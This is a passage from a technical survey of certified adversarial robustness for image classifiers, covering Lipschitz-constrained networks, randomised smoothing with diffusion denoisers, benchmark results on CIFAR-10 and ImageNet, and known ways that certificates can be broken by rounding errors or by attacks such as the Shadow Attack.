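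If B is the bound and L the true constant, using B makes each certificate smaller by a factor of B/L. Take two images of different classes at a distance D. To certify both at radius ε, the network needs a margin of at least √2·B·ε on each. The difference between the two class scores must therefore change by at least 2√2·B·ε between one image and the other, but it can change by at most √2·L·D. This requires

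D ≥ 2ε · B/L

If the bound on the Lipschitz constant is exact, two images from different classes need only be 2ε apart for both to be certified, because the balls of radius ε around them then do not overlap. If the bound is four times too large, they must be 8ε apart. Training for certificates then makes the network smoother than robustness requires, which lowers its accuracy.

### How training enforces the bound

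Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix W by its spectral norm, which gives the layer a Lipschitz constant of 1. Power iteration estimates the norm by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by W and then by its transpose, rescaling it each time, until it points in the direction that W stretches most.

Spectral normalisation limits the largest singular value but allows the others to be much smaller. A feature that shrinks by 20% at each of 20 layers ends up at about 1% of its original size, and any margin that depends on it shrinks too. Orthogonal layers avoid this loss. An orthogonal matrix satisfies WᵀW = I, so all its singular values are 1 and it preserves the length of every vector.

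Ordinary gradient steps do not keep a matrix orthogonal. Brau and colleagues describe three remedies:

- The trainer can add the penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss. This brings W close to orthogonal, but without a strict guarantee.
- The trainer can adjust an unconstrained matrix θ and use W = exp(θ − θᵀ) in the layer. The transpose of this exponential is also its inverse, so W is orthogonal whatever θ is.
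- The trainer can start from an orthogonal W and multiply it by another orthogonal matrix at each step, which keeps it orthogonal throughout.

Convolutional layers are harder to constrain because they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. BRONet, the network of Lai and colleagues, uses a Fourier transform to split the convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and makes each matrix orthogonal.

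The activation function matters too, because ReLU discards everything below zero. Many Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which takes features in pairs and puts the larger one first. MaxMin only reorders the features, so it preserves the length of the feature vector. With orthogonal layers, it makes the product bound tight. Attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

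None of this produces wide margins. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, put the certificate into the training loss. Their GloRo networks have an extra class, ⊥, which means "cannot certify". In the tighter version of their method, as Brau and colleagues write it, the score of this class is

F_⊥(x) = max over j ≠ y of F_j(x) + √2·L·ε

where y is the predicted class. This is the runner-up's score plus the most that it could gain on the winner within the budget. Suppose that the top two scores are 1.0 and 0.5 and L = 1. At ε = 36/255, F_⊥ is 0.7, so the network certifies its prediction. At 108/255, F_⊥ is 1.1 and the answer is "cannot certify".

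Training uses an ordinary classification loss in which ⊥ is never the correct answer, so an image with the right label but too small a margin still adds to the loss. The trainer computes L from the weights, so gradient descent can lower the loss by widening margins or by reducing L. On MNIST, a GloRo network reached 63% certified accuracy at the large radius of 1.58.

Later losses distribute the pressure to increase margins differently. The loss that Lai and colleagues use puts less pressure on images whose margins already exceed the target, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for the others.

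### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The best recent results come from *LipNeXt*, in which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled a 1-Lipschitz network to two billion parameters. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so that apart from a possible sign change it just shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts, moving a quarter of its features by one position in four directions, and mixes features with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts reduced certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%.

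Training multiplies each matrix by an approximately orthogonal one, computed from only a few terms of the exponential series to save time. These small errors build up, so the trainer restores exact orthogonality once per pass through the data.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results without extra training data. The Cayley network dates from 2021 and AOL, which uses almost-orthogonal layers, from 2022.

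| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

Clean and certified accuracy have both improved since 2021, but a network can still gain in one while losing in the other. AOL has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 and the lowest clean accuracy. The larger LipNeXt beats the smaller one on clean images and at 36/255, but not at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset. A 512-million-parameter version trained with added generated images reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255.

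Certified accuracy is much lower on ImageNet. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) introduced LiResNet, a GloRo network whose simplified structure allows more layers. Hu and colleagues compare it with later networks, again without generated data. They trained a separate LipNeXt model for each of the two radii. The larger radius is common in work on randomised smoothing.

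| Network | Parameters | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt certifies 3.6 points more than BRONet but has 23 times as many parameters. BRONet trained with generated images reached 40.7%, almost the same as LipNeXt. LipNeXt's lead is larger at radius 1, but the network it is compared with there is about 39 times smaller, so the result does not separate the benefit of the design from that of size. Clean accuracy is also well below the 76.1% of the ordinary ResNet-50 that Dubey and colleagues used.

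Size seems to help, and the gains had not levelled off in the range that Hu and colleagues tested. On 400 ImageNet classes, they doubled the width of a 32-layer LipNeXt twice, making it about 16 times as large, and certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 26.2% and then 30.0%. Extra depth helped less, with accuracy rising only from 26.2% to 26.8% when they went from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width.

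### Errors in the certificate

A certificate is reliable only if the program that computes it is accurate. Power iteration approaches a layer's spectral norm from below, so stopping early underestimates the norm and makes the certified radius too large. If the estimate is 1% too low at each of 20 layers, the product of the estimates is 18% too low and the certified radius is 22% too large.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) showed that an attacker could exploit such faults in earlier certifiers. Brau and colleagues describe a case in which the original GloRo code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier and proved it correct with a program-verification tool. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet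 and colleagues, 2026) also reports critical errors in existing code for orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers.

The theorem assumes exact numbers, but even correct code rounds them. LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues caution that its guarantee therefore depends on rounding throughout the system. Rounding probably affects few of the images in the tables, but an attacker could look for those few.

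### A Lipschitz classifier made of training points

A classifier can have a global Lipschitz bound without any trained weights. Let A and B be the training images of two classes, and let dist(x, A) be the distance from x to the nearest image in A. Define

f(x) = ½ · (dist(x, A) − dist(x, B))

and predict B if f(x) is positive and A if it is negative. This is exactly the prediction of a nearest-neighbour classifier. Moving x by δ changes its distance to any fixed image by at most ‖δ‖, so dist(x, A) and dist(x, B) also change by at most ‖δ‖ each. Half their difference therefore changes by at most ‖δ‖, so f is 1-Lipschitz everywhere.

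The sign of a single score, f(x), decides the class, so the certified radius is |f(x)|. If an image is at distance 3 from its nearest neighbour in B and 5 from its nearest in A, its certified radius is 1.

Von Luxburg and Bousquet studied distance-based classification with Lipschitz functions in 2004. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula, up to a constant factor, but lets A and B contain every possible image of each class, so its classifier can differ from one that looks up a finite training set.

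The construction shows that a classifier can look up training examples and still have a bounded Lipschitz constant. Although the predicted label changes abruptly at the boundary, the score that determines it changes gradually. Deep k-nearest neighbours lacked this protection because it measured distances between the features of an ordinary network. By the product rule, a lookup in the feature space of an extractor φ with Lipschitz constant L_φ has a certified radius of |f(φ(x))|/L_φ. This radius is close to zero for an ordinary network but could be large enough to be useful for an orthogonal one.

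Measuring distance between raw pixels gives a good bound but a poor classifier, because two photographs of the same object may differ at almost every pixel. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) identifies another weakness, proving that a single-neighbour classifier is inherently non-robust at any input x that could have either label. As the training set grows, images with both labels appear closer and closer to x, and |f(x)| shrinks toward zero. With enough neighbours, the classifier is as robust as the best possible one.

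Leino and colleagues use a similar construction to defend global bounds against the objection that local bounds, which cover only the ball around one image and are never larger than the global one, can certify more. They prove that if a network can certify a finite set of points with local bounds, some other function gives the same answers and certifies all of them with a global bound. They build this function from the points, and its output grows with the distance to the nearest-neighbour boundary. They caution that training may not find such a function.

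### How far apart the classes are

A classifier can be robust only if images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, since otherwise an attacker could turn two of them into the same image. Yang and colleagues tested whether real datasets meet this condition by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class, with pixel values from 0 to 1. One of these datasets, Restricted ImageNet, groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine.

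| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Twice the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.01 |

Every distance is larger than 2ε once a few duplicate images with conflicting labels and some very noisy images are removed from the last two datasets. Yang and colleagues prove that if whole classes are separated in this way, the distance-based classifier is perfectly accurate and robust. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data.

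This is a good argument against the idea that overlapping classes cause the trade-off, but a much weaker argument that anyone can learn the ideal classifier. Two CIFAR-10 images are within 2ε only if all 3,072 values differ by less than about 16 brightness steps, which almost never happens with unrelated photographs. The measurements also do not show that a test image is close to training images of its own class. A test image of a dog could be 0.22 from the nearest training image of a cat and 0.4 from the nearest training image of a dog.

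Yang and colleagues trained networks that were almost perfectly accurate and robust on CIFAR-10, although they included the test images in the training data. This shows that an ordinary architecture can represent such a classifier for those images, but not that the classifier would work on new ones.

Their other experiments suggest that generalisation is the main obstacle. An adversarially trained network kept about 93% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 training images, but only 43.5% on test images. For TRADES, a related method that penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images, randomly switching off neurons during training reduced the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from about 43 to 26 points. Most of that reduction came from lower accuracy on attacked training images, since accuracy on attacked test images rose by less than 4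 points.

### The law of robustness

A smooth classifier may also need far more parameters than an ordinary one. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters that fits n training examples with d input dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they prove that

L ≥ √(nd/p)

A network needs about n parameters to fit n examples, but with only that many, its Lipschitz constant L must be at least about √d, where d is the input dimension. Keeping L near 1 takes about nd parameters.

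The theorem has three main assumptions. The labels must contain some randomness that the inputs do not explain, and the model must fit the training data more closely than this noise allows, so that it memorises part of the noise. The parameters must have a bounded size, and the model's output must change smoothly with them. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant on nearly all of them:

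P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−d·t² / (2cL²))

where c is a constant. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, for example, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.

In outline, the proof supposes that the labels are random, half +1 and half −1. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L cannot be near both values often, and at least one of them has a probability of only about exp(−d/L²). The function therefore fits all n examples with probability about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so for one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

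Bubeck and Sellke speculate that robust ImageNet models need 10 to 100 billion parameters. They multiply 14 million images by an effective dimension, which they guess is about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. The result depends heavily on both numbers. One estimate they cite puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, which would give only 560 million parameters. The usual training set has only 1.3 million images, which lowers any such estimate about tenfold. LipNeXt's two billion parameters may therefore be too few or more than enough, and we cannot tell which from its 41.2% certified accuracy.

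The law gives a necessary condition, so adding parameters does not guarantee a robust model. It also applies only to models that fit the training data below the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training earlier could avoid its conclusion. A model with a large global L may still be robust near real images, since its steep parts may lie elsewhere. For two-layer networks, the case with unbounded weights remained open in 2021, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) revisits that case.

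Robustness on new images is a separate matter, as Bubeck and Sellke's own example of a smooth fit makes clear. They place a smooth bump at each training image, with the height of its label, and add the bumps together:

f(x) = Σ h(‖x − xᵢ‖) · yᵢ

where h falls from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. If the training images are at least 1 apart, f fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d. It needs n(d + 1) numbers, which for CIFAR-10 is about 154 million, exactly enough to store the training images and their labels. On any image more than 1 away from all of them, its output is zero.

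## Randomised smoothing, with and without a denoiser

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the input, each with fresh random noise, and returns the most common answer. The noise keeps this answer stable when the input changes slightly. Unlike a Lipschitz network, the classifier needs no constraints on its layers.

### The smoothed classifier and its certificate

Let f be any ordinary classifier, known here as the base classifier, and let z be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The smoothed classifier is

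f̂(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + z) = c )

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move x to change this answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up. Then f̂ gives the same answer for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

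Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If σ = 0.5 and the base classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "panda" and 1% "gibbon", the certified radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. With a 70% to 30% split, the radius is only 0.26. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 1 covers an attack that changes one value by all 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 values by about 8 steps each.

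The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. We know only that f classifies a share p_A of the noisy copies of x as A. Among all classifiers for which this is true, we look for the one that returns A least often after the attacker moves x by δ. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that this worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and returns B only on the far side. The noise along δ is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the boundary is at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. If the attacker moves x by less than this, more than half of the noisy copies are still classified as A. With only two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, so the distance equals R.

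The bound is tight. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B would change its answer, so these two probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius. Earlier proofs gave smaller radii, which can leave much of a model's robustness uncertified. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) compares a smoothed network with one certified through differential privacy, the tool used in the first proofs of this kind. The two classified almost the same share of CIFAR-10 images correctly, 81.57% and 81.14%, but at a radius of 0.05 the smoothed network certified 75.75% and the other 51.65%.

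Smoothing makes class probabilities change gradually with the input, even if the base classifier f jumps from one label to another between neighbouring images. Let p_c(x) be the probability that f answers c for a noisy copy of x. Cohen and colleagues note a later result that Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, at every input and for every f. A perturbation δ can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount. The two values cannot become equal until ‖δ‖ reaches R, which gives another proof of the theorem.

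The vote overrules small pockets of wrong answers near an image, but it does not move classes farther apart. Cohen and colleagues show that if f is linear, the smoothed classifier is identical to f and R is exactly the distance to f's boundary.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. To certify one image, Cohen and colleagues proceed as follows:

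1. They classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as their guess for class A.
2. They classify 100,000 new copies and count how many receive that answer.
3. From the count they compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above ½, they return class A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), using the bound for p_A. Otherwise the procedure abstains.

The second sample has to be new because choosing the winner and measuring its share on the same copies would overstate the share. The last step replaces p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this makes the radius useless when p_A is at most ½, although the full formula may still certify a positive radius. For example, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.10, the procedure abstains, while the full formula gives a radius of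 0.29.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n copies receive the same answer, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.001^(1/n). This limits R to 3.20σ for 10,000 copies and 3.81σ for 100,000, an increase of less than a fifth for ten times as many copies.

The procedure has up to a 0.1% chance of returning too large a radius for an image. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable in security-critical uses, and add that a lower error rate would require many more noisy copies. The need for more copies seems overstated. If the vote among 100,000 copies is unanimous, reducing the chance of error to one in a million lowers the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy barely depends on the confidence level.

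The running time is a more serious drawback. On one consumer graphics card, certifying an image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Prediction without a certificate is much faster, at 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies. In this mode the system abstains unless the top class leads the runner-up by more votes than chance would explain. If only two classes receive votes, the top class needs at least 67 of the 100. At σ = 0.25, the system abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

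An attacker can also try to make the system abstain. A perturbation slightly shorter than R cannot change the winner, but it can make the vote so close that the system usually abstains. The certificate rules out a wrong answer from the ideal vote, but it does not guarantee that a system using few samples will answer.

### Putting a denoiser inside the vote

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet image has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radius is around 1. The noise hides small perturbations along with many of the details a classifier needs, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images.

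Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a denoiser, g, in front of an existing classifier, f, which they left unchanged. The base classifier becomes f(g(x + z)), and the vote works as before. They trained g partly to restore the clean image and partly to make f give the denoised image the same label as the clean one. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, this raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 4% to 33%. Without access to the classifier's gradients, they trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers and still reached 31%. They also used the method to certify image-recognition services run by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai without changing the services' models.

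The certificate does not depend on whether the purifier g can remove an attack. The theorem holds for any function of x + z, including a random one, so it holds for a denoiser and a classifier together. An attacker who knows an input that makes g produce nonsense, or who has an exact gradient through every denoising step, still cannot change the winner within the certified radius, because moving x by δ can shift the probabilities only by the amounts the theorem already allows. A poor denoiser lowers p_A, which makes the certified radius smaller or the answer wrong, but the certificate remains valid. Salman and colleagues describe the method as turning adversarial defence into the problem of removing Gaussian noise. The theorem would also cover a lookup in a reference set if the lookup ran on each noisy copy of the input before the votes were counted.

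The first condition is that the purifier receives only the noisy copy, never the original input. GDMP's guidance would violate this condition because it pulls the purified image toward the original input, so part of the attack would bypass the noise. The second condition is that the output for one copy does not depend on earlier copies. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards, which would be given false certificates.

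The theorem also helps explain why DiffPure resists small ℓ2 attacks better than ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. DiffPure adds noise equivalent to σ ≈ 0.17, so even a unanimous vote of 100,000 runs could certify a radius of only about 0.6. This radius is larger than the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 but much smaller than the ℓ2 length an ℓ∞ attack can reach.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model. The model expects noisy images in the form that DiffPure gives it, √α · x + √(1 − α) · z, while smoothing produces x plus noise of standard deviation σ. Multiplying the smoothed image by √α makes the two match if

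σ² = (1 − α)/α

with σ measured on the model's own pixel scale, from −1 to 1. A σ of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale is 1 on that scale, so α = ½. The defender finds the time step with this α, denoises the image and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

The denoising takes a single pass through the diffusion network and gives a blurry image that is mostly faithful to the original. Denoising in many small steps gives sharper images but may add details that belong to another class. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the fresh noise added at each step, which destroys information about the original. Their tests support this explanation, since a multi-step method that adds no fresh noise did better than a single pass. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, it raised a standard classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but needed 35 passes for each copy.

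Some of the advantage of diffusion models also comes from training on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained one model only on noise of σ = 0.5 and another on the full range. When they denoised CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5, the classifier scored 60.1% with the specialised model and 72.3% with the general one.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The tables show certified accuracy by ℓ2 radius. Each figure uses whichever of several noise levels gave the best result at that radius, so no single system achieves a whole row. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) retrained the classifier to handle the denoiser's errors.

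| ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained classifier, Cohen and colleagues | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Custom denoiser, Salman and colleagues | 33.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser, retrained classifier, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

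| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained classifier, Cohen and colleagues | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Custom denoiser, Salman and colleagues | 56.0% | 41.0% | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser, retrained classifier, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

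Diffusion denoising helped most at small radii. At radius 3 on ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues reached 13.1% certified accuracy, well below the 23.4% of the best classifier trained specifically for smoothing. They suspect that the diffusion model generates content from the wrong class when an image is very noisy.

Hedayatnia and colleagues traced this loss to errors in predicting the noise. If the model predicts ẑ when the true noise was z, both with standard deviation 1, the denoised image is

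x + σ · (z − ẑ)

so the same prediction error does more damage at a higher σ. During training, they adjust the noise by a gradient step to raise the classifier's loss, denoise the result and train the classifier on it. This differs from ordinary adversarial training because the search changes the noise and leaves the image alone.

Their ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of up to five points. They also used a smaller classifier than Carlini and colleagues. In a direct comparison using that smaller classifier, retraining raised certified accuracy from 62% to 74% at radius 0.5 and from 13% to 29% at radius 3. Simpler retraining, on randomly noised and denoised images, reached 68% and 22%. The adversarial search therefore accounts for half the improvement at radius 0.5 and slightly less than half at radius 3. On CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy at radius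 0.25 is 69.6%, lower than the 76.7% of Carlini and colleagues, who again used a larger classifier.

Other researchers have recently tried to reduce the computation required. In ImageNet timings from *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), diffusion-denoised smoothing took about 8.5 times as long as plain smoothing. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* that DensePure, a version with many denoising steps and an extra vote, can take 52 minutes to certify one image. Their model learns to give a clean image and its noisy versions similar internal features, so that it denoises and classifies in a single pass. They report that it beats the method of Carlini and colleagues on ImageNet by 5.3% on average, and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, with about 1/85 of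 the computation.

A faster certificate may depend on extra assumptions. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, against 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. But the new method calculates the effect of the noise using a linear approximation of the network near each input. Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not need this approximation, so the two figures do not represent the same kind of guarantee.

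Researchers also summarise results by the average certified radius over all test images. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can achieve an arbitrarily large average. They also found that training methods that raise the average improve robustness on easy images but reduce it on hard ones. Certified accuracy at stated radii is therefore the safer measure.

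### Choosing the noise level

The results of Carlini and colleagues on ImageNet show what each noise level costs:

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit. With 10,000 copies, σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius above 0.8, however robust the classifier is. A defender who wants any certificates at radius 2 must use σ = 1.0, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images by almost 23 points compared with σ = 0.25.

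One remedy is to choose σ separately for each image, but an attacker might then change the image so that the system picks a different σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. One smoothed model chooses σ and certifies that choice, and a second classifies the image with the chosen noise. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and the chances of error in the two certificates add up. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1.0 was 15.6% to 20.0% higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier methods with variable noise. Prediction took about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing.

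### Large images and the ℓ∞ norm

An ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to R/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. At R = 1, this is 4.6/255 for CIFAR-10, but only 0.66/255 for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values. To cover 4/255 on ImageNet, R must be about 6.1. Certifying that radius would require σ of at least 1.6, even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, and the table above shows how much accuracy is already lost at σ = 1.0.

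Other kinds of noise do not solve this problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a noise distribution protects every possible base classifier against ℓ∞ changes of size ε, its variance must grow in proportion to dε² for 99% of the pixel values. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) similarly finds that, when noise is drawn independently for each pixel value, Gaussian noise gives certificates with essentially the best possible dependence on d.

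Cohen and colleagues had pointed out that larger images tolerate more noise. If neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing, averaging them removes much of the noise and little of the picture. For an image that has merely been enlarged, σ could grow in proportion to √d and the ℓ∞ radius would stay the same. Real photographs gain fine detail with resolution, so their higher noise tolerance only partly offsets the shrinking of the ℓ∞ radius as d grows. The impossibility result covers only certificates that must hold for every base classifier, so a method that uses knowledge of the particular network might avoid it.

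### Certificates and rounding errors

Rounding can make a smoothing certificate false. Voráček and Hein showed this with a classifier that takes a single pixel value. It subtracts 210/255 from its noisy input, adds 210/255 back and checks whether it has recovered the same number. The check would always succeed in exact arithmetic. With rounding, it still succeeds for essentially all noisy copies of 210/255, but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. The standard procedure with σ = 0.5 therefore certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the input 0 is only 0.82 away and receives the other label.

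Rounding leaves some information about the original value in each noisy copy. The theorem relies on two nearby images sharing many possible noisy copies, but when all 3,072 values are rounded, they may share almost none. Voráček and Hein extended the trick to CIFAR-10, with the ten classes merged into two. Their classifier had a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although each image had an adversarial example within distance 1.

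Voráček and Hein also describe a corrected procedure that adds almost no overhead for ordinary images. When they applied it to normal classifiers, the certificates hardly changed. The greater danger is therefore that a dishonest vendor could fake certificates on a known test set, rather than that ordinary certificates are badly wrong. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) exploited rounding in deterministic certificates and found adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear models and of a network checked by a leading verification program.

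### Certificates for wrong answers

A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same for nearby inputs, so a wrong answer can also be certified. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploited this with the Shadow Attack in *Breaking certified defenses*. The attacker makes a change that is far larger than the certified radius but hard to notice, such as a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas. Penalties discourage sharp edges in the pattern, large shifts in average colour and differences between the changes to the red, green and blue channels. The attacker averages the loss over 400 noisy copies of the image so that most of them receive the same wrong label.

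The smoothed classifier then gives a wrong answer with a certificate. In one example, it labels a black swan as a hook. The certificate is still true because every image within its radius receives the same label. The original photograph lies outside that radius.

| Mean certified radius | Natural images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
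| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues state that the attacked images have larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this is true only at σ = 0.25. To save time, they tried only ten wrong classes on ImageNet, so a fuller search might find larger radii. Either way, the radii overlap too much for a defender to tell attacked images from natural ones by the size of the certificate.

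Publishing the radius may even help an attacker, who can rule out every smaller change and use the radius to judge how far to move. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) used this information to build an attack. The attack found the smallest adversarial perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median perturbation was more than 10% smaller.

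## How much each defence depends on the training set

A certificate covers changes to the input of a finished model. It does not cover changes to the data behind the model, and both families of defence learn their classes from a training set. This dependence can take four forms:

- The defence may have to consult stored examples whenever it classifies an input.
- It may need a great deal of data to reach a given level of robustness.
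- It may fail on inputs unlike the training data.
- Someone may tamper with its data, or extract private data from the finished system.

### Replacing one training point

If the training set is two points on a line, one from class A at −1 and one from class B at +1, a nearest-neighbour classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, at 0. A 1-Lipschitz model with the widest possible margins does the same. Its score can rise by at most 2 between the points, so the widest equal margins come from scores of −1 and +1 at the two points, which forces f(x) = x in between. The Lipschitz nearest-neighbour classifier, whose score is half the difference between the distances to the two classes, gives the same function there. Both models label the input 0.5 as B, with a certified radius of 0.5.

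If the B point is replaced with one at +3, both boundaries move to 1, and the score between the training points becomes x − 1. Both models then label 0.5 as A, again with a certified radius of 0.5.

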